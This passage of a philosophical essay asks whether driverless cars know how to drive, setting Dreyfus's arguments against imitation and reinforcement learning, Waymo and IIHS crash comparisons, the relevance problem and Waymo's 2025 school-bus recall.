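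This is the kind of failure Dreyfus described. Each rule is sensible in most situations, since vehicles usually follow their lanes, but no one had foreseen how the rules would combine when someone walked a bicycle across the road. A trained network may well have done the classifying, but people chose the classes, the assumptions about where objects in each class would go, and the rule about ignoring earlier positions. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. This fixed one rule, but other unforeseen combinations would still have to be found through failures like this one.

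### Learning by imitation

The most direct way to learn driving from examples is imitation learning. Developers record people driving. For each recorded moment i, they have the sensor data xᵢ and the path yᵢ that the driver went on to take, for example as a list of positions over the next few seconds. From the same sensor data the network computes a path f(xᵢ; θ), where θ stands for all its weights. Training looks for the weights that make the average gap between the two paths as small as possible:

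L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

N is the number of recorded moments, and the double bars denote the distance between the network's path and the driver's. If the paths are one metre apart at one point and two metres apart at the next, the squared distances are 1 and 4, which add up to 5.

The weights start out random, so the first paths are useless. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the mistake, as Dreyfus explains in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*. After many of these adjustments, the network's paths come close to the drivers'.

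This formula has a weakness when a driver has more than one good option. Suppose half the drivers pull out around a parked van and half wait behind it. The path with the smallest average gap lies between the two, and may well run into the corner of the van. Developers can avoid this by training the network to give probabilities for several paths.

The procedure contains no rules about vans or bends. The formula is a rule, but only for adjusting weights, and it would work just as well for copying handwriting.

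Imitation also reverses the order in Stuart Dreyfus's account of learning to drive, since the network starts with particular situations instead of rules. Hubert Dreyfus had no objection to this. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he says that people acquire many skills early in life by imitation or trial and error, and that he described an adult learning from an instructor only to make the process as clear as possible. He also thought that neural networks showed how past experience could shape a response without the brain storing memories of particular occasions.

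### How small errors compound

During training, the network's mistakes don't affect the next image it receives, because the recording always shows where the human driver went. Once the network is driving, if it steers ten centimetres too far to the right, its next camera image comes from a place where the human drivers seldom were. It has fewer training examples from such places, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger, and the car may end up somewhere no careful driver would have put it.

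Suppose that in familiar situations the network makes a wrong decision with probability ε. In the worst case, one wrong decision makes every later one wrong too. If the drive consists of T decisions, an error at the first spoils all T of them, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is then at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of one in a thousand and ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the formula gives about 5 wrong decisions out of 100, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't spread. This is an upper limit, since real cars often recover, but it grows roughly with the square of the length of the drive. Engineers therefore distinguish open-loop tests, which compare the network's path with a recording, from closed-loop tests, in which the network drives, often in a simulator. A network can do very well on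 open-loop tests and still drive badly in closed-loop ones.

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem at Carnegie Mellon around 1990, when he trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van using camera images. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so his recordings had hardly any examples of steering back to the middle. He made some by shifting the images to look as if the van had drifted to one side, and working out how a driver would have steered back.

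A human learner gets examples like these by driving badly. Dreyfus thought this kind of feedback was essential to learning a skill. When a response turns out badly, the learner begins to distinguish that situation from others that had looked the same, and so to respond to it differently. A network trained only on recordings of other people's driving gets no such feedback on its own.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

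A network can get this feedback through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own actions. In 1992 Dreyfus explained the method with the example of a device that learns the shortest route across a city. At each junction the device picks a direction, observes the distance to the next junction, and updates its estimate of the distance from the junction it just left to its destination. After enough trips it chooses the right direction at every junction, without making a map or planning a route.

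Since trial and error on real roads would involve crashes, developers do most of this training in simulation. The network chooses an action, the simulator works out what the car and everyone around it do next, and a formula turns the result into a reward. The formula might add points for progress, take some away for harsh braking and take away a great many for a collision. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total:

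J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, E is the average over many drives, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. In simulation, the car can hit the same cyclist a thousand times without hurting anyone while the network learns to avoid him.

Dreyfus was more favourable to reinforcement learning than to almost anything else in AI. A device that learns this way, he wrote, "needs no omniscient teacher, just feedback from the world", and he thought this fitted the way people acquire most of their skills. He cited a backgammon program that had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player. But he saw no way for such a device to handle situations unlike those it had met in training. He later added that a researcher has to define what counts as success.

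A badly chosen reward can spoil the result. If the penalty for collisions is large enough compared with the reward for progress, the car does best by staying parked. In simulation, the feedback comes from the simulator rather than the world. If the simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the training will leave out people who cross elsewhere, as Uber's design did.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can partly make up for each other's faults. By imitating recordings of people, a car can learn ordinary, considerate driving, which is hard to capture in a reward formula. Reinforcement learning in simulation lets it practice recovering from mistakes and handling dangers that are too rare or too risky to record.

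### End-to-end models and the effect of scale

Engineers can use imitation or reinforcement to train one part of a car's software or all of it. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that maps sensor input to a planned path. Because training adjusts the whole network together, engineers don't have to decide in advance that everything on the road is a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The network can develop whatever distinctions help it produce a good path, but this also makes its mistakes harder to diagnose. Uber's software recorded each class it assigned to Herzberg, while an end-to-end model might not leave a record that is as easy to read.

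Developers have been combining parts of the driving software that used to be separate. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, studies models that predict what other road users will do and plan the car's own path in one network. The models learn from recorded driving and produce a path piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* describes work by Naumann and colleagues (2025) on enlarging end-to-end models and giving them input from more cameras. Some developers also add models that reason in words. A car using any of these models could still have hand-written checks, such as one that rejects any path through a red light.

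The Waymo researchers studied how much such models improve with more data and computing. They used about 500,000 hours of driving, which would take someone who drove for an hour every day nearly 1,400 years. They found that performance improves predictably, following a power law in the computing used in training, as it does for language models. Each tenfold increase in computing reduces the error by about the same proportion, so each further improvement takes more computing than the last. If that proportion were a fifth, to take an invented figure, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computing.

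The researchers also found that, to make the best use of more computing, model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. If the computing needed is roughly proportional to model size times data, then ten times as much computing should go with a model about four times as large and about two and a half times as much data.

These gains are mostly averages over many situations, and most driving is routine. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that adding rare scenarios helps more than adding random ones. But someone, or a program someone designed, has to pick out the rare scenarios that matter.

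People drive passably after a hundred hours or so, while the network needs 500,000. But before their first driving lesson, people have spent at least sixteen years walking, crossing roads and sitting in cars, and the network has to get all its experience from the recordings. A follower of Dreyfus might say the difference shows that the network can't be learning what people learn, but it is better evidence that driving draws on a great deal of background than that a network can't acquire that background.

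### What counts as similar

In his second line of defence, Dreyfus accepts that networks work without rules about their task. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed out that a network is useful only if it generalises, that is, responds correctly to new cases of the same type as its examples. They then asked what makes a new case the same type.

Their argument, which Hubert later repeated and extended, goes roughly as follows. Everything is similar to everything else in an indefinite number of ways, so any set of examples fits many different types. People usually agree on which type is meant because they share a sense of which similarities matter. A network that lacks this sense may do well on every example and then get a new case wrong. The designer can prevent some of these errors by restricting how the network can generalise, but then the network has only the intelligence the designer built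 in for one context, and won't adapt to others. So a network will reliably generalise as people do only if it shares their sense of similarity.

Dreyfus illustrated this with a story about an army project to train a network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs it hadn't been trained on, but failed completely on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source for the story and it may be a legend, but networks can make this kind of mistake. In a car, the recordings might include the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network could then match the recordings almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on, and never brake for anything in the road.

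In a sense the network in the story made no mistake, since sunny and cloudy forests really are different. Dreyfus considered calling this "an alien sort of intelligence", but argued that a network that grouped things differently than we do couldn't learn our skills or find its way about in our world. He came to think that people share a sense of similarity largely because they share a kind of body. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he argued that even a good model of the brain would also need a model of a human body and its needs.

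Known errors by driverless cars give this argument some support. The Tempe crash fits what the brothers wrote about designers. Uber's engineers had decided in advance which things were alike, and their categories worked well enough until the car encountered someone who didn't fit them. But because people had fixed the categories, we can infer little from the crash about which ones a network would have learned on its own.

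In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, a few minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo said its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks were persistently pointing in different directions. The cars had detected the pickup, but the software apparently treated it too much like a truck moving under its own power. A person would see it as a load and expect it to follow the tow truck.

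Waymo fixed the problem with a software update, as Dreyfus would also have expected. He wrote that networks cannot recognise when what they have learned is inappropriate, so a person has to notice the failure and supply new examples. But he predicted much worse than occasional errors with oddly towed trucks. In 2002 he thought it overwhelmingly likely that a network without a body would fail to see the similarities people do, and would look "hopelessly stupid" in the human world. Waymo's cars now carry passengers every day among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which they could hardly do if they grouped things in ways alien to people.

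### What human driving data supplies

This is probably because the cars learn from human drivers. Drivers ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road, but they steer around a brick or a pothole, even though those two look nothing alike. Imitation learning penalises a network for any difference between its path and the driver's, so the network has to treat the bag much like empty road, and the brick much like the pothole. The recorded paths already reflect the human sense of what matters, wherever that sense comes from, so the network can pick up much of it without having a body that a brick could hurt.

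Dreyfus anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that when people train a network on examples, the person who decides which examples are good is "furnishing the intelligence", and the network merely captures it in its weights. That may be true, but it concerns only where the skill came from. Human apprentices also get their sense of what matters largely from other people, and nobody concludes that they lack it. Dreyfus would have to show that what the network captures differs from what the apprentice learns.

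His better point is that networks can't detect when their training no longer applies. The recordings show which things drivers treat alike, but only in the situations recorded. They also show what drivers did, but not why. If a driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow it, the network has to connect the slowing with the ball. It might instead connect the slowing with the parked cars on both sides of the street, which would give almost the same results until a ball rolled across an open road. More data from narrow streets wouldn't help distinguish the two.

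Dreyfus also considered changes so great that even the human trainer doesn't know the right response, such as the energy crisis of 1973. Traffic seldom changes that much at once. When it does change, as it did when electric scooters appeared on city streets, human drivers have to adapt too, and the network can then learn from their recorded paths. Until those recordings exist, the car has to rely on whatever similarities it has already learned.

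Developers can test how closely those similarities match ours. They could show a network someone pushing a bicycle, someone pushing a pram and someone dragging a suitcase, all crossing at the same place and speed, and check whether it slows for all three. They could then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the shadows, and check whether its path stays the same. If it passes with objects common in its training data but fails with a rarer one, such as a wheelbarrow, it has learned which particular things drivers slow down for but not what those things have in common.

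## What the crash record shows about skill

Ryle judged a marksman by his record over many shots and in changing wind, and driverless cars have now driven enough miles for people to judge them in a similar way. This suggests an argument from performance, which doesn't depend on how the software works. Its premises are that (1) reliable success across varied conditions shows know-how, and (2) some driverless cars crash less often than people do. It concludes that those cars know how to drive. The argument also assumes that crashing less often counts as success at driving.

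### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Raw crash counts are nearly useless for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Companies must report driverless crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police.

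In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, a team led by Waymo's own researchers, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026) reports that injuries fell most in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the 2025 comparison to 271.3 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

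The researchers calculate the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then adjust it to match where Waymo drives within each city. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2, the rate people would have if they drove where Waymo does. The researchers also raise the number of human injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported.

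They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles count toward the human rate, just as a Waymo car counts toward Waymo's rate no matter who hit it. Counting such collisions only once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

By this method, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, to about 3 where the benchmark predicts about 58. The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by type:

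| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary, following another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
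| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of a per-mile crash comparison still depends on how researchers build the benchmark and on where and in what conditions the cars drive. Waymo's benchmark, for example, doesn't adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages. The correction for unreported crashes is a national figure that may not fit these cities. Removing that correction would lower the human rate only to about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's.

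Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains very little of their lower rate of injury claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

### An independent study and the other companies

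The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

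The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on two crashes.

The two studies differ most in their crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which probably includes many quieter streets, and did not correct for unreported crashes. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. A rough check is to compare the figures least favourable to Waymo, which are its own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers across all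 four cities. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though its count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Empty cars can't account for the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

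Premise 2 is therefore well supported for Waymo on city streets. There is much less evidence for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, but could not calculate a rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. An earlier study of San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that the companies had reported to California regulators and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, but it covered only about 750,000 Cruise miles.

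Because the mileage is missing, Jang looks at what kinds of crashes the cars have, not how often they crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into someone else about once for every eight times someone ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Leaving out Waymo hardly changes the estimate, but so few crashes remain that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly one in two.

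Jang also found reason to be cautious about studies that rely on the companies' crash descriptions. A language model given these descriptions identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, so Jang used the contact points for the rear-end comparison. Human readers may be less easily misled, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description.

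### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet with the same chance gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, this probability must be no more than 5%:

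n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving 275 million miles without killing anyone.

Waymo had driven just short of this distance by the end of June 2026. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July and reached roughly 350 million by early December. But that threshold applies only if there have been no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

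The threshold also depends on the benchmark. The figure of 1.09 covers all American roads, including freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. On city streets, Teoh and colleagues found that about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By that standard, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than people would have none about a third of the time.

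Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. At its present pace, Waymo would take about 55 years to drive 11 billion miles.

These calculations ignore everything about the cars except their mileage. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any developer would take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it drives at all, and that the miles should add to this confidence. But he agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove. Another difficulty is that Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software, so they aren't the record of any one driver.

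All this matters a great deal to a regulator but less to the question of skill. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths and are better evidence of how a car drives day to day.

### Where the success comes from

A driver can avoid crashes by reading situations well. She might see that a man beside a parked car is about to open its door, and move over. She can also avoid crashes by never being drunk or tired, never looking away, seeing in every direction at once, or just going slowly. Driverless cars have all of these other advantages, none of which requires understanding what is going on.

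The human benchmark includes drivers who lack practical skill and situational understanding. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, mentioned drivers who are impaired, drowsy or inattentive when he presented the results, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Streetsblog USA called the bar set by human drivers "way too low". Teoh and colleagues say their benchmark shows how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive.

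Sobriety and attention alone probably don't explain Waymo's record. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Even if these groups didn't overlap and removing these factors prevented every crash in them, nearly half of fatal crashes would remain. Waymo's crashes with a serious injury or death are down by 95%. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's category is made up mostly of injuries rather than deaths, and police reports surely miss a lot of distraction. But it suggests that sensors, caution and perhaps judgement also account for a good deal of the reduction.

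The types of crash also give clues about skill. Single-vehicle crashes have almost disappeared, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes a comment that the cars "have never run off the road into trees". Staying on the road mostly takes attention and a sensible speed. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did, which they could do by watching the car ahead and keeping their distance. The smallest reduction in the table is in front-to-rear crashes, but in most of these someone else hits the Waymo, which a driver can do only so much to prevent.

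Turning left across oncoming traffic is a better test of judgement, and Levy and Murnane used it as their model case of work that computers could not easily take over. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Driverless cars may make fewer such turns, and the result depends partly on how a language model sorted the crashes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers cannot handle left turns.

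A car that reliably turns left in safety knows how to turn left. A sceptic could reply that it doesn't judge the gap as a person does, because its radar measures the oncoming car's speed directly. That seems a poor reason to deny it know-how, since sharp eyesight doesn't count against a human driver's skill. The use of radar is a better reason to doubt that the car has skilled coping in Dreyfus's sense, because the car may be responding only to the length of the gap in seconds.

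Caution is harder to count as skill. Driverless cars were stationary at impact in 65% of their same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. The crash data don't show whether each car had stopped to let a danger pass, as a good driver would, or had stopped where no sensible driver would.

The ideal comparison would be with people who are sober, alert and careful. Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of such a driver, who watches the road and reacts quickly. It can't calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In another study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more interesting,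 because a driver can't prevent someone else from running a red light just by being sober. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and quick braking may explain much of the result.

### What crash counts leave out

Many failures to read a situation don't end in a crash. A car that stops in front of a fire station, or blocks an ambulance because it can't work out which way to move, may do serious harm by causing a delay that no crash database records. A car that drives into a lane closed for roadworks and stops among the cones has also misunderstood the scene, but the mistake won't appear in its crash record unless the car hits something.

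Waymo says its comparison covers the danger from cars that stop unexpectedly, because it includes any collision in which another vehicle hits the stopped Waymo. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison doesn't count it. There is a fair reason for this, since police records treat human drivers the same way, but the exclusion matters more for driverless cars if they stop in odd places more often than people do.

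The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it would not include the incidents that led California to ban Waymo from them in November 2026. And it counts only injuries to people. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a passenger who said the car had run over a dog, which the company confirmed.

These omissions matter more for the argument from performance than for road safety. If the aim is to reduce injuries, then injuries are the right thing to count, and a few blocked streets may be an acceptable drawback. But the argument requires evidence of reliable driving, which includes making way for ambulances and keeping out of closed lanes. Attention, good sensors and caution help least in these situations, because a car can detect everything in a scene and still misinterpret it. Stopping is usually the safest response for a car that cannot interpret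 a scene, but it may be the wrong one in front of an ambulance. Crash counts are therefore least informative about the situations that would best distinguish understanding from careful driving.

The record also comes from cars that drive only in mapped areas and can get help from a person, so the conditions are less varied than premise 1 requires.

### Judging people by results

One reply is that we also judge people's skill by their results. An examiner passes a learner after watching her drive for less than an hour, and an insurer sets her premium by her claims. Neither asks whether she applies rules or responds to the situation as a whole. Dreyfus himself said that driving, unlike ethics, has an external criterion of success. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of state highway safety offices, criticizes people for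 expecting driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record.

The reply is right that it would be unfair to demand evidence about a car's inner workings that nobody demands about a person's. But an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test only because he already knows a lot about people. A learner who handles a dozen junctions well can almost certainly also tell when a police officer is waving her through, because she has understood gestures since infancy. The same inference doesn't hold for a car, which might handle a million junctions well and still fail to understand the officer's gesture.

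People also don't judge human drivers by crashes alone. Someone who drives at fifteen miles an hour and stops whenever he is unsure might never crash, but other drivers would not call him skilled. A driving examiner can fail a candidate for hesitating too much, even if the candidate never endangers anyone.

It is therefore fair to ask for more kinds of results, and researchers can collect them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system called Autoware, both in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it crashed and checked it for 14 separate driving competencies. It had 6 of the 14 and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. Premise 2 is plainly false of Autoware, so Waymo's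 record can't be assumed to hold for other self-driving systems. Both kinds of test found Autoware lacking. Using both would tell us more about a car that seldom crashes, because a missing competence would show which parts of driving its crash record had failed to test.

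## Knowing which facts matter in a situation

To keep out of a closed lane, a car must detect the cones and recognise that they matter. Its software has to deal with thousands of facts about a busy road, such as the colour of a parked van, the speed of each cyclist and the width of the hard shoulder, but only a few affect what the car should do next. Finding those few is the relevance problem. Dreyfus recalled in his 2007 paper on Heidegger and AI that Minsky was convinced a computer would acquire common sense once it had a few million facts about objects and their uses. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which of those facts were relevant at a given moment.

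### The narrow problem and the wide one

This difficulty is also called the frame problem, a name first used for a narrower problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces it to researchers who tried to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. Suppose a program contains the statements "the van is parked", "the light is red" and "the car is in the left lane", along with a rule that changing lanes puts the car in the right lane. After a lane change, the program can deduce that the car is in the right lane, but not that the van is still parked or the light still red, because the rule doesn't mention them. A programmer could add a statement for every fact that each action doesn't change, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts she would need nearly 100,000 statements. Or she could have the program assume that nothing changes except what its rules specify, which works as long as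 she has thought of all the rules.

A driverless car mostly avoids the narrow problem because its sensors measure the scene many times a second, so it doesn't have to deduce that the light is still red. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on this principle at MIT in the 1980s and described it as using the world as its own model. The narrow problem remains for things the sensors can't currently measure, such as a cyclist behind a van, and for deciding which information to keep when one fact changes. Uber's software got that decision wrong in Tempe. Each time it reclassified Elaine Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions, although the new label didn't make them any less accurate.

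Dreyfus considered Brooks's approach an important advance but thought it left out the wide problem, because the robots responded only to a small, fixed set of features. A robot can learn where everything is from fresh measurements and still not know which things matter. Wheeler defines the wide problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system with nothing magical in it can think and act in ways sensitive to what is relevant in its context. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, as an engineer would see it. A robot working out the consequences of an action can never be certain that it has considered everything important, but it has to act eventually, and on a freeway it has to act very soon.

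### The regress of contexts

In the 1970s Minsky suggested that programmers could collect the facts that normally matter in a typical situation, such as a birthday party, into a structure called a frame. A frame for freeway roadworks might list cones, closure signs, workers and a lower speed limit, and the program could ignore everything else. Dreyfus objected that a set of frames isn't in any situation. Before the program can use its roadworks frame, it has to pick out the facts that show it has come to some roadworks. For example, it has to distinguish cones that close a lane from cones stacked on the back of a truck. So the program needs a frame for recognising when the roadworks frame applies, then another for recognising when to use that one, and so on.

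This extends the earlier regress, which Brey illustrated with the word "hot", from single words to whole situations. The argument has three premises:

1. Which facts matter depends on the context.
2. A program can recognise a context only by applying a rule to some of the facts.
3. Which facts that rule should use depends on a wider context.

So a program can't recognise any context unless it has already recognised another or someone has fixed one for it. In a passage from 1992 that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus gives the example of a program analysing a picture. To see two dots as eyes, it must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must have told the hair and the outline apart from the shadows. It can pick these out as relevant only if it expects faces, as it would in a picture of a home but not in one of the weather.

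If the program is given rules of thumb to narrow the search, it still has to choose the right one, and that choice also depends on the context. Wheeler also cites the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who argue that a program can't determine whether a stored fact is relevant until it has retrieved it, even though the aim was to retrieve only relevant facts.

Another answer to the relevance problem comes from Herbert Simon, whose work Dreyfus had assessed for RAND. Simon argued that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, and that they ignore a great deal along the way. On this view, only an ideally rational machine would face the relevance problem. Wheeler replies that if people choose their shortcuts to suit the context, the problem returns, and if they use the same shortcuts everywhere, there is no reason to expect the facts they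 ignore to be irrelevant. A car that considered only the twenty nearest objects would always finish its calculation in time, but it would sometimes leave out an ambulance approaching from behind.

Driverless cars can act despite the regress because their designers make sure that every calculation ends in time to steer. To do this, the designers must have settled which facts matter, either by hand or through training. If Dreyfus was right, we should therefore expect the cars to do well in the contexts their designers provided for, but elsewhere to detect what is in front of them and respond to the wrong features of it.

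### Why people seemed to escape the problem

Dreyfus claimed that the relevance problem doesn't arise for someone who is already involved in a situation. His example is a teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corners of her classroom and attends to the chalk marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, she is drawn to open the windows. She takes for granted that writing on the board does nothing to the windows, even if she writes "open windows". She doesn't work any of this out, because years in classrooms have changed how a classroom looks to her. She responds to a change only if changes of that kind have mattered before, and she treats everything else as staying the same unless her familiarity with the room suggests checking it.

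Dreyfus admitted that this covers only what happens within one context. The problem returns when the context changes, as when a driver comes over a hill and finds a crash in the road. To address this, he borrowed Merleau-Ponty's idea that other situations that were relevant in the past stay at the edge of a person's experience and draw her attention. A driver on an open freeway has met roadworks before, so a distant orange shape can catch her eye before she knows what it is.

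Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied rabbits' sense of smell, to show that a brain could work like this. In Freeman's model, a sniff sets off activity across the rabbit's whole olfactory bulb, which then settles into one of several stable patterns. These patterns come from what the rabbit has learned, and each reflects what a smell means to the rabbit, such as something to eat, rather than its chemistry. So the rabbit doesn't have to identify a carrot first and then look up its relevance. Dreyfus thought this made even the general problem, that anything might be relevant to anything else, look solvable.

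Wheeler agreed with much of this but thought Dreyfus's solution was incomplete without an account of how a machine could be involved in a situation. He borrowed the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists have no good reason to abandon a troubled approach until a workable rival exists. Freeman's work on rabbits is a start on such a rival, though finding a carrot by smell is much simpler than understanding what is happening on a road.

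Saying that the problem doesn't arise for people, without explaining how they avoid it, mostly describes their success, but it does give a useful standard of comparison. An experienced driver facing a stopped school bus stops without weighing up a list of considerations, most of which never occur to her.

### The school-bus recall

American school buses have flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off, and drivers have to wait until the arm goes back in. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after the press reported that a Waymo hadn't waited. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it close to children who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm.

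Waymo recalled its software that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, sometimes calculated that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then "reasoned that it should proceed", in Waymo's words, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

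The features were not new; the problem began with a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. In the first case Waymo knew of, on September 22, a car slowed to five miles an hour for a bus, then kept going. By mid-November the company knew of 12 citations for the same behaviour and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had new software by November 17.

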